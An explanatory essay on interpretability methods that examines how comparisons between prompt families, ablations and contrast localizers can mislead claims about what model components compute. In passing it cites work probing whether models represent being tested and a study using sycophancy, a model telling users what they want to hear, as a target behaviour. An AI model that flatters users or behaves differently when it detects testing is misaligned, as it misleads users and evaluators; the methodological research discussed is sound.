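# Inferring what a language model computes from its activations: the limits of comparing prompt families

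## Prompt families, activations and claims about function

A language model is a neural network that reads text and scores every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. People choose how the network learns, but nobody writes down the steps it ends up using to get from the text to the scores. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps from the network's internal numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this approach with behavioural study, in which researchers treat the model as a black box and record only which outputs go with which inputs.

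Much of this work starts by comparing two prompt families. A prompt family is a set of many prompts that all seem to call for the same thing, such as adding two numbers or making a verb agree with its subject. The researcher runs the model on both families and records its activations, the numbers that each part of the model produces while it processes a prompt. Some part may be far more active on the sums than on the sentences. A researcher who concludes from this that the part does addition is making assumptions, and understanding them requires a rough picture of what the parts are.

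### From a prompt to next-token scores

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of similar layers. A competent speaker continues the prompt "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", not "is", because the verb agrees with the subject, "keys", rather than the closer singular noun, "cabinet".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We assume here that each of the five words is one token. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that also encodes the token's position. These five vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, which holds one vector for each token position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that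 does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another. Its vectors contain hundreds of numbers in small models and can contain tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP block (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. For the position of "cabinet", a head computes a weight for every token up to and including "cabinet", and the weights sum to one. It then takes a transformed copy of the vector at each of those positions, mixes the copies according to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at "cabinet". In symbols, the head adds

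$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

at position $i$, where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that the model learned in training. A head that put most of its weight on "keys" could bring the information that the subject is plural to the place where the model has to choose a verb.

The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in that list, and multiplies the list back down to the original length:

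$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

After the nonlinear function $\sigma$ is applied, each entry of the longer list is the activation of one MLP neuron. The MLP block has access to only one position, so at "cabinet" it can use the fact that "keys" is plural only after an attention head has moved that information there.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "cabinet" by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit for "are" is higher than the logit for "is" by $d$, then "are" is $e^d$ times as probable as "is".

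Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the final vector in the stream equals the starting vector plus whatever each attention head and MLP block has added. A researcher can therefore split the logit of "are" into the amounts that the separate parts contribute, an approach that *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) develops in detail. This additive structure is also why it makes sense to speak of components, which are parts that researchers treat as one unit: an attention head, an MLP block or a single MLP neuron.

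Language models have many components. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still study, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Among a quarter of a million neurons, some will differ in activation between almost any two sets of prompts.

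### Four families of prompts

Four families recur in this literature.

| Family | Example prompt | Expected next token | Computation the prompt is meant to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | Find the subject and match the verb to its number |
| Name resolution | When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to | Mary | Work out which person receives the book |
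| Factual recall | France, whose capital, | Paris | Retrieve a fact learned in training |
| Arithmetic | 23 + 14 = | 37 | Add two numbers |

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) includes the agreement and capital-city prompts among its ten tasks and scores each task with a continuous measure. For agreement, the measure is the probability of the plural verbs minus that of the singular ones. For capitals, it is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of a wrong capital such as "Rome". A continuous score reflects small changes inside the model even when its top answer stays the same. Researchers in the field began studying arithmetic fairly late. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first work to connect mechanistic interpretability with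 mathematical reasoning.

The name-resolution family differs from typical tests of coreference, in which two expressions, one of them a pronoun, refer to the same person or thing. A standard test item, reprinted in *Knowledge Authoring for Rules and Actions* (2023), reads "Daniel was in the kitchen. Then he went to the studio" and asks where Daniel is, which requires connecting "he" with Daniel. The prompt about John and Mary contains no pronoun. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced this family under the name indirect object identification, points out that a three-step rule is enough to solve it: collect the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Hanna and colleagues class the task as situation modelling because people cannot give things to themselves, but the rule gets the answer without any notion of giving.

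Across 100,000 of these prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. They proposed a circuit for the task, meaning a small set of connected components responsible for the behaviour. Some of the heads in that circuit detect that a token has occurred before. Such a head could matter a great deal for John and Mary but not help at all with Daniel and "he". The prompt family is therefore a narrow stand-in for coreference, and findings about it are mainly findings about repeated names.

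A model may also process prompts from the same family in different ways. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced circuits for individual prompts of this type and found that the circuits fall into distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small, the circuit depends heavily on the order of the names, so the model may process "John and Mary" differently from "Mary and John". In Pythia-160M, another small model, lower-level changes of wording matter more. Quirke (2026), in the single-author preprint *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, uses prompt families as experimental tools without assuming that they match any division inside the model. That seems right, because the distinction between addition and agreement comes from the person who writes the prompts and may not match a division inside the network.

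### The inference from difference to function

The reasoning that leads from a comparison of families to a claim about a component has this form:

1. The component's activations differ between prompts from family A and prompts from family B.
2. Family A calls for a computation that family B does not call for.
3. So the component performs that computation.

Neuroscientists have long used a similar method. Hanna and colleagues recount that researchers located the brain's language network by finding regions that respond more to well-formed sentences than to lists of non-words, and inferred that those regions help process language.

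Anyone with enough prompts can check step 1 by measurement. Step 2 is a judgement about the prompts, and it can be wrong. The repeated-name rule shows that a prompt family may require less than its author intended. But the argument is weakest at step 3, which does not follow even when steps 1 and 2 are both true.

Suppose that a neuron is much more active on prompts like "23 + 14 =" than on prompts like "The keys on the cabinet". The neuron might help add the numbers. It might also respond to digits, which appear only in the sums, or to a total that earlier components have already worked out. Or its activation might rise on sums without affecting anything later in the network. The gap between the families would be the same in all four cases, so it gives no reason to prefer one explanation. A confound is a difference between the families, such as the presence of digits, that could explain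 the activations without the computation of interest. Removing it helps, but the last two explanations would remain possible even if the families differed only in the computation.

What could tell them apart is a different sort of evidence. Two things are correlated when one tends to go with the other: the neuron is active when the prompt is a sum. To intervene is to reach in and change one of them, then see what happens to the other. A researcher can run the model on "23 + 14 =" again with everything the same except that neuron, whose activation she holds at some other value, and check whether the model still prefers "37". If the answer changes, the neuron made a difference to it. If nothing changes, the correlation was real but the model did not depend on the neuron for this prompt. (Or other components made up for the loss, which does happen.)

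Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interpretability studies often report correlations in language that only an intervention could justify. Their running example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If the activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can claim that refusal is predictable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer could encode something else that affects both the activations and the behaviour. If she changes the layer's activations and the refusal rate changes, she can claim that the intervention alters refusal under the conditions she tested. This does not establish that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the intervention would have the same effect on new kinds of prompts.

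Interventions can also mislead. Setting an activation to zero can push the model into a state it never otherwise reaches, because, as Hanna and colleagues note, activations are rarely zero in ordinary use. Any resulting damage may come from that disturbance rather than from losing what the component contributed.

### Five things "function" can mean

The word "function" in step 3 covers at least five claims, which need different evidence. An attention head and the agreement prompt are enough to show the differences.

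The weakest claim is that the head *responds* to agreement, meaning that its activations on agreement prompts differ from its activations on other prompts, such as sums. This is only step 1, and it leaves open what else the head responds to. Barez and colleagues report that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. A neuron that stands out in one comparison might therefore stand out in many others.

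A head *carries information* about agreement if its activation at "cabinet" reliably predicts whether the subject was "key" or "keys". The usual tool for testing this is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations. Information that a probe can recover is called *decodable*. A neuron can respond to a prompt family without carrying this information. For example, it might be equally active on every agreement prompt, which distinguishes the family from others but doesn't help predict whether the verb should be "is" or "are". A head can also carry the information without responding to the family, if it encodes singular and plural clearly but has the same average activation on agreement prompts as on sums. And a probe can recover information that no later part of the model uses.

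To claim that the head is *needed*, a researcher has to remove its contribution and find that the model gets agreement wrong more often. This technique, called ablation, replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or some other neutral value. But Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output only after the experimenter has knocked out the heads that normally do so. Because of such backups, removing a component can have little effect even if the intact model uses it. Similarly, in early tests on the same model, knocking out any one MLP block except the first left performance on the name task good, while knocking out all of them after the first destroyed it.

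That first MLP block also shows why *needed for this task alone* is a separate claim. The model needs the block to resolve names, but it might also need it for agreement, capitals and sums, and we can't find out by testing names alone. If every task depends on a component, removing it reveals little about how the model does any one of them. Li and Subramani therefore ask for specificity, the degree to which removing a component harms one task more than others. They measure it as the accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit, minus the average it loses when they remove other tasks' circuits. If the result for agreement is near zero, its supposed circuit is no more important to agreement than other tasks' circuits are.

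The strongest claim is that the component performs a computation that can be *reused elsewhere*. Quirke tests this by taking a component's activation from one prompt and placing it in another that asks for something different. If an activation from an addition prompt holds the instruction to add, it should push the model towards the sum when placed in a matching subtraction prompt. Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the next, a point Quirke shares with *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), another single-author preprint. A failure to transfer also does not show that the component did nothing in its original prompt. The model may spread a computation over many components, or rebuild it step by step as the text goes on, in which case no single activation would hold enough of it to transfer.

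## What else differs between two prompt families

"23 + 14 =" and "France, whose capital," call for different computations, but they also differ in their words, their symbols and the kind of answer they require, and one may be harder for the model. Any of these differences could be a confound. Researchers have measured how much several of them matter, and the results are fairly discouraging for simple comparisons, though not in every case.

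### Differences in the text

Vocabulary and topic are the most obvious confounds. "France, whose capital," is about geography and "The keys on the cabinet" is about household objects, so a neuron that responds to place names would separate the two families perfectly even if it played no part in recall.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often words alone explain a contrast. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features whose activations differed most between text with and without reasoning. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into non-reasoning text. Depending on the combination,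 between 45 and 90 per cent of the features activated. For the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning passages that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No feature passed every test. A few words are therefore enough to activate most of these features. The features could still matter when the model reasons, since the words and the reasoning usually occur together.

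Whole test sets can have the same problem. In the preprint *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined 400 prompts that researchers use to study whether a model represents being tested. The "testing" prompts are multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" prompts are real requests from users. A classifier that used only word counts separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993. (AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random testing prompt above a random deployment prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) If a model's activations also separate these prompts, that is weak evidence that the model represents being tested.

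Prompts can differ in digits and punctuation even when the computation is the same. "23 + 14 =" and "twenty-three plus fourteen equals" express the same sum, but only the first contains digits and symbols. Punctuation matters particularly when researchers read activations at the last token, which here is "=" in one prompt and a word in the other. But punctuation doesn't always make a difference. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) clusters a task's prompts by how the model processes them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompts with commas and prompts with full stops ended up in the same clusters in equal numbers.

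Prompt length and token position can change together. "The keys on the old wooden cabinet" is longer than "The keys on the cabinet", so the model has to produce the same verb two positions later, which can itself change the activations. Length alone separated Noël's test prompts only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.595, but its AUROC was 0.799 on a set of harmful and harmless instructions that researchers use to study refusal.

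Two prompt families can differ in word frequency. "France, whose capital," and "Kyrgyzstan, whose capital," both call for the name of a capital, but "France" appears far more often in the model's training data. Tokenizers also tend to split rare names into more tokens, so prompts that differ in word frequency often differ in length too.

The template is the fixed wording around the parts of a prompt that vary. For example, "23 + 14 =" and "How much is 23 plus 14?" use different templates for the same sum. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found that the "how much is" prompts formed their own cluster in a Llama model.

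Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a much starker difference between templates. They traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and measured the overlap between two circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections found in both divided by the number found in either. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits from the same group and almost none between circuits from different groups. Circuits for name resolution also differed between templates, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In one case, they tried to use the circuit from one agreement prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, but the model shifted towards singular verbs instead.

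They conclude that nobody may ever find one comprehensive circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. That may be too pessimistic. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies prompts that ask a model to rate something, reports that the circuits before and after rewording the instruction for one task in Qwen2.5-7B overlapped by 74.9 per cent. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlap by only 65 to 70 per cent, so the rewording changed the circuit no more than drawing a new sample would. The results may differ because the rewordings were slight or because the model was much larger than GPT-2 small.

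A component that appears in the circuits for two templates may work differently in each, and a list of components would not show the difference. Franco and colleagues found one attention head in GPT-2 small that copies the right name to the output whichever order the names appear in. When the right name comes second, the head relies on a signal that seems to mark the second item in a pair. When the right name comes first, that signal would indicate the wrong name, and the head receives more general cues about parallel structure.

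### Differences in the answer

"The opposite of hot is" and "What is the opposite of hot? (a) cold (b) wet" differ in answer format, since the model has to answer the first with a word and the second with a letter. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, combined seven relations, such as antonyms and past tenses, with three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. For each prompt, they added up the outputs of the few attention heads with the largest causal effect on the answer. For the same relation, the resulting vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large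 Language Models* (2025) had already reported that multiple-choice prompts about different relations cluster together.

The format also affected what the model produced. When Opiełka and colleagues took the antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts and added it while the model processed "salty →", the probability of an opening bracket rose the most, by 53 percentage points. The vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points. The researchers had chosen the heads used to build these vectors for their causal effects, so intervening on a model does not by itself remove a confound.

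A mismatch in format ruins some comparisons but not others. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports an experiment on Gemma-2-2B that kept the target prompts fixed and changed only the comparison prompts. For sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the target prompts were multiple choice, and comparing them with ordinary web text made the method fail completely. For a task about the content of the input text, the same kind of mismatch gave a very different set of connections, but the final intervention still worked.

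Prompt families can also differ in the identity of the answer token, apart from its format. A component near the end of the network that raises the logits of numbers would be more active on sums than on capitals, even if other components did all the adding. Comparing "23 + 14 =" with "I wanted bus 37, so I waited for number" keeps the answer token the same: both lead to "37", but only the first requires addition.

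Difficulty varies within a family as well as between families. "2 + 3 =" and "68 + 57 =" are both sums, but the model is likely to be less certain about the second. If one family is harder overall, a component that responds to uncertainty will look specialised for that family.

Finally, the model may answer one prompt correctly and the other wrongly. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) compared GPT-2 small's failures and successes on 300 name-resolution prompts, of which it got 239 right. They counted an answer as right only if the model actually output the correct name, a stricter test than Wang and colleagues' comparison of two names. The feature that best distinguished failures from successes responded to the word "keys" and was about 56 times more active on the failures. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which one person gave another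 "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. Removing the feature did not help, as accuracy on the "keys" prompts went from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new prompts with four other random seeds, the "keys" prompts remained hard, but a different feature best distinguished failures from successes each time.

A common precaution is to keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. In this dataset that would leave just three "keys" prompts out of 45, so the filter would replace a difference in correctness with one in vocabulary.

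### Separating digits from calculation

Suppose a unit's activation is 0.5 times the number of digit tokens in the prompt, and each digit is one token. "23 + 14 =" contains four digits, so the unit's activation is 2.0. Factual prompts contain no digits, so it is 0. If every addition prompt has four digits, the family means are 2.0 and 0, and a researcher might well call this an addition unit.

To find the mistake, she can use a crossed design, which includes every combination of the two factors she wants to separate. Here the factors are whether the prompt contains digits and whether it requires a calculation.

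| | Calculation needed | No calculation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Digits present | "23 + 14 =" → 2.0 | "Copy 5826:" → 2.0 |
| Digits absent | "seven plus five equals" → 0 | "France, whose capital," → 0 |

The effect of digits is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row:

$$\frac{2.0 + 2.0}{2} - \frac{0 + 0}{2} = 2.0.$$

The effect of calculation is the average of the left column minus the average of the right:

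$$\frac{2.0 + 0}{2} - \frac{2.0 + 0}{2} = 0.$$

The original comparison used only the top-left and bottom-right cells, where digits and calculation always occur together.

A crossed design can also reveal an interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the other. A second unit might have an activation of 2.0 on "23 + 14 =" and 0 in the other three cells. Its digit effect and its calculation effect would both be 1.0, but neither average would describe it well, because it responds only to calculations written in digits.

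The design controls only for the factors the researcher crosses. "Seven plus five" is an easier sum than "23 + 14", so difficulty still varies down the left column. Crossing the computation with all nine confounds at two levels each would take $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ kinds of prompt, and some of those can't exist, such as a hard sum that requires no calculation.

In a preprint, Noël crossed six ways of presenting a prompt as a test with six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, keeping the task text identical in all 36 pairings. For each pairing, Noël subtracted the average activation on "ordinary use" prompts from the average on "test" prompts to get a direction. Two directions from the same pairing, built from different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from two different pairings had a similarity of 0.37. So the directions depended heavily on how Noël had phrased the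 contrast, and hardly at all on the tasks.

The choice of pairing matters for published claims about whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and the usual score ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 depending on the pairing. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in the score. Four models are too few for a precise estimate, but the finding about directions covers ten models from four families.

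### Other remedies and their gaps

Minimal pairs take less work than a crossed design. "The key on the cabinet" and "The keys on the cabinet" match in length, template and topic, and differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. But the correct verb also changes, from "is" to "are", so a component that responds to the subject's number and one that promotes a particular verb will both show a difference. The pair can help find components that carry the subject's number, but it can't isolate agreement from everything else the model does, because both prompts require agreement.

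Counterbalancing the answers means making each answer equally common on both sides of the comparison. A researcher could match every sum with a copying prompt that has the same answer, or make "(a)" correct in half of the multiple-choice questions. This balances the correct answers, but not the model's actual answers if it makes more mistakes on one side.

Using several templates reduces the influence of any single wording, but averaging the results can hide differences in how the model treats each template. Reporting each template separately is more informative, and so is holding some back. The researcher selects a component using one set of templates and tests it on the held-out ones. Success there is good evidence that the result is not a quirk of the original wording, but the new templates may share a confound with the old ones. No fixed number of templates is enough in every case. Noël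 estimates that ranking models reliably takes about nine pairings of phrases if the models differ as much as published scores imply. With the smaller differences that Noël measured, no number of pairings would have reached the usual standard of reliability.

An untrained or incapable model provides a baseline for how much activations differ between prompt families without the ability being studied. A network with random weights has not learned to add, but its activations still differ between "23 + 14 =" and "France, whose capital," because the tokens differ. If a trained model shows no larger difference, the comparison provides no evidence about addition. A model that has learned language but can't do the task is a stricter baseline, since it has also learned to tell digits from place names. Control tasks serve a similar purpose for probes. Even a clear gap between the capable and the incapable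 model may come from some other skill that only one of them has.

### Two contrasts under stress

An independent researcher's forum study of Gemma 3 270M, a small model, began with ten abstract and ten concrete terms. The abstract terms appeared in prompts like "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is" and the concrete terms in prompts like "One of the components of limestone is", so the template changed along with the category. The sparse-autoencoder features active on the two groups of prompts had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.059, which suggested that the model handled abstract and concrete terms very differently.

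The researcher then put all twenty terms into the same four neutral frames, such as "Tell me about limestone", and the overlap rose to between about 0.17 and 0.24. With the bare terms, it was 0.154. The original templates had exaggerated the separation but had not created it. In about 280 sentences from Wikipedia, the overlap was 0.325, higher than the 0.28 to 0.29 the researcher had previously found for contrasts described as weak, such as animate versus inanimate. However, the Wikipedia test read activations at a different position in the text.

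Changing the frames could not fix problems with the terms themselves. Roughly 30 per cent of the features that favoured one side in at least four of the five frames seemed to reflect accidental properties of the word list. One apparently responded to the letter "m", which several of the concrete words contain.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, ran more varied tests on attention heads in two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters. They looked for heads that help the model use a clarifying word to settle the meaning of an ambiguous noun, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the 14-million model, two heads in layer 3, (3,1) and (3,2), increased their attention to the clarifying word at about the time in training when the model got better at distinguishing meanings. But the clarifying word always came immediately before the noun, so a head that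 simply attends to the previous word would have looked much the same.

So Rivière and Trott subtracted each head's usual attention to the previous word. By the end of training, only (3,2) still gave significantly more attention to clarifying words. They also put other words between the clarifying word and the ambiguous one, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Then (3,2) attended mostly to "of", while (3,1), which had failed the first test, still attended to "friendly". When a verb settled the meaning instead, as in "He swung the bat", an almost entirely different set of heads responded. In the 410-million-parameter model, however, several heads attended to the clarifying word regardless of its position or part of speech.

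The researchers then disabled the candidate heads and, for comparison, other heads in the same layers. They scored each model by the share of variation in human judgements of meaning that its activations could explain. The small model scored 0.15, and disabling the candidate heads lowered its score by about 0.03 more than disabling the others did. The larger model scored 0.524, and the extra drop was 0.001, with no detectable effect in its best layer. The larger model, whose heads were more general, depended less on any one of them, perhaps because it has 16 times as many heads and their roles overlap.

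## Comparing activation levels between prompt families

Rivière and Trott could examine each attention head individually because there were so few. A larger model produces hundreds of thousands of activations at every token, so researchers need a way to choose which ones to examine closely. The simplest way is to rank the activations by how much they differ between two prompt families.

Neuroscientists found the brain's language network in much the same way, by comparing its responses to sentences and non-words. They call this kind of contrast a localizer. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to language models, and others have since built on its method.

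### Ranking units by their t-statistic

The units in these studies are the individual numbers in the residual stream, counted separately after each layer. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers therefore has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. The researcher runs the model on prompts from conditions A and B and records every unit, either at the last token or as an average over all tokens. For each unit she then computes Welch's t-statistic:

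$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \dfrac{s_B^2}{n_B}}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_A$ is the unit's mean activation in condition A, $s_A^2$ is the variance of its activations there, and $n_A$ is the number of prompts in that condition. The numerator is the difference between the two means. The denominator estimates how much that difference would vary by chance from one sample of prompts to the next.

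Suppose we record two units on four sentences and four lists of non-words.

| | Sentences | Non-words | Difference in means | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Unit 2 | 10, 30, 30, 50 | 0, 20, 20, 40 | 10 | 0.87 |

Unit 1 has a variance of 2/3 in both conditions, so its t-statistic is 3 / √((2/3)/4 + (2/3)/4) ≈ 5.2. Unit 2 has a larger difference in means but a much lower t-statistic, because its activations vary much more within each condition.

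Finally, the researcher keeps the 1 per cent of units with the highest t-statistics, which is 1,310 units in this model. Because the rule ranks units, it selects this many even if the model has nothing specialised for condition A. The t-statistic also grows with the number of prompts, so a high value shows that a difference is reliable but not necessarily that it is large. Even a large, reliable difference does not show that the unit affects the output.

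### Reverse inference

A localizer starts from a known process, such as reading a sentence, and records which units are active. Researchers usually want to go the other way and conclude from a unit's activity that the process is under way. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack examined this step, known as reverse inference, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). He used Bayes' rule. If $F$ means that the process is under way and $A$ means that the region is active, then

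$$P(F \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(A \mid F)\,P(F) + P(A \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)}.$$

The difficulty comes from $P(A \mid \text{not } F)$, the probability of activity when the process is absent. For example, a unit might be active on 90 per cent of the prompts that require addition, in a collection where 10 per cent of prompts do. If the unit is also active on 5 per cent of the other prompts, its activity raises the probability that a prompt requires addition from 10 to 67 per cent. If it is active on 45 per cent of the others, its activity raises that probability to only 18 per cent, even though it responds to addition prompts equally well in both cases.

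A localizer estimates this term from a single control condition, such as lists of non-words. But computer code, equations and random characters are also alternatives to ordinary sentences, and a unit that barely responds to non-words may respond strongly to these.

### The language network

AlKhamissi and colleagues used 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 lists of twelve non-words from the brain research. They read activations at the last token and kept the top 1 per cent of units. To test whether these units mattered, the team set the units' activations to zero and measured accuracy on the benchmarks SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which mainly test grammar, and GLUE, which tests broader language understanding. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of units of the same size. The table gives average accuracy over their ten models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

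| Benchmark | Intact model | Language units zeroed | Random units zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 80.8% | 34.4% | 78.0% |
| BLiMP | 82.7% | 58.7% | 80.8% |
| GLUE | 56.5% | 41.3% | 54.0% |

After the ablation, several models scored close to 50 per cent on BLiMP, which is chance because the model chooses between two sentences. Their writing also became incoherent. Mistral-7B, for example, continued "The quick brown fox" with the words "fox" and "fool" run together over and over.

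The researchers also recorded the selected units' responses to new material. The units' responses to sentences, scrambled sentences and nonsense sentences followed a pattern similar to the human language network's. The units responded less to equations, C++ code and random characters than to natural language. This partly answers Poldrack's concern, because the researchers estimated the response to several alternatives instead of one.

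The original contrast has a flaw. Tokenizers split non-words into more pieces than ordinary words, so AlKhamissi and colleagues cut the prompts to a maximum of 12 tokens. A sentence of common words would stay nearly whole, while a list of non-words would lose much of its length and could end in the middle of an item. The researchers read the activations at that endpoint, so some units may have qualified because they respond to word fragments.

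The ablation results also provide little evidence that the units are specific to language. The units are needed for language, but they may be needed for everything else too. Neuroscientists believe in a separate language network partly because people with damage to it can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic. The models showed no such separation. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input, and so can't do any task given to it in words.

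### The outlier objection

Hanna and colleagues offer a less interesting explanation for the damage. Some neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and models are so sensitive to these outliers that storing their values less precisely can ruin performance. A method that looks for differences in activation is liable to select these neurons because their activations are so large. Setting those activations to zero, which is disruptive in any case, would then harm the model whatever the task.

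The argument is not decisive because the localizer ranks units by the t-statistic rather than the raw difference in means, and the t-statistic does not depend on scale. Multiplying every activation of unit 1 by 20 raises the difference in means from 3 to 60 but leaves the t-statistic at 5.2, because the denominator grows by the same factor. Large activations alone therefore don't get a unit selected, though an outlier could still be selected if it responded reliably to the difference between sentences and non-words.

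The random sets can't settle the question, because AlKhamissi and colleagues drew them from the units that the localizer had left out. If the localizer had picked up the outliers, no random set could have contained them. The results for individual models are mixed. In Gemma-2B, zeroing the top 46 units, 0.125 per cent of the total, cut accuracy on SyntaxGym from 80.2 to 38.2 per cent. Zeroing outliers would be expected to do this kind of damage, but so would zeroing a very compact language network. Zeroing random sets of 1 per cent of the units lowered accuracy to 65.9 per cent, so Gemma-2B probably needs some units outside the supposed language network. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the top 163 units made no difference to accuracy on SyntaxGym, and it took the full 1 per cent to lower it to 54.1 per cent.

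A better comparison would be to zero random units with equally large activations. If zeroing those did as much harm as zeroing the language units, the outlier explanation would look right.

### Localizers for arithmetic and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried the same approach on two other brain networks, with weaker results. The first is the multiple demand network, which responds more to hard problems than to easy ones across many kinds of task. They looked for its counterpart in a model by comparing 100 hard sums, such as 151 + 192, with 100 easy ones, such as 7 + 15. The second supports theory of mind, the ability to reason about what people believe. For this network, they used only ten stories in each condition. In one false-belief story, a family leaves a game at 3–3 and is still on the way home when it finishes 5–3, so they are wrong about the score. The control stories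 involve outdated records instead of mistaken people. In one, novels still portray a country as prosperous after a plague has ruined it.

The researchers counted only three of ten models as having specialised units for reasoning, and only four for theory of mind. Phi-3.5-Mini looked specialised for reasoning: zeroing its arithmetic units lowered its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 40.3 to 32.1 per cent, while zeroing random sets of units did no harm. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, zeroing the localised units lowered accuracy by 9.0 percentage points, and zeroing random ones lowered it by 9.4. Some of the models could not have shown much either way. Falcon-7B, for example, scored 24.8 per cent before any units were zeroed, which is about what guessing would give on questions with four options.

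Two of the same researchers then took part in a larger test, which found less support for the method. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, ran both localizers on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. The researchers zeroed the top 1 per cent of units, the bottom 1 per cent and 15 random sets, and tested the models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks and three mathematical ones. Zeroing the top units did not consistently harm performance more than zeroing the others. On MATH, a benchmark of written mathematics problems, zeroing the bottom units harmed performance significantly more than zeroing the top or random units.

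Jamaa and colleagues' formula suggests that the bottom units had reliably higher activations on the easy sums than on the hard ones, because the lowest t-statistics are the most negative. These units distinguish the two conditions as the top units do, but in the opposite direction. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least active, which would make the result very strange, but the formula doesn't imply that idle units do the model's mathematics. The result is still a serious problem for the localizer, because it means that favouring hard sums was a poor guide to which units the model needed for MATH.

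On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, zeroing the arithmetic units lowered scores more than zeroing the units selected using the theory-of-mind stories. Perhaps the arithmetic units help with demanding tasks of any kind, or with following instructions. The models had to answer with the letter of an option, so damaging their ability to follow instructions would have lowered every score.

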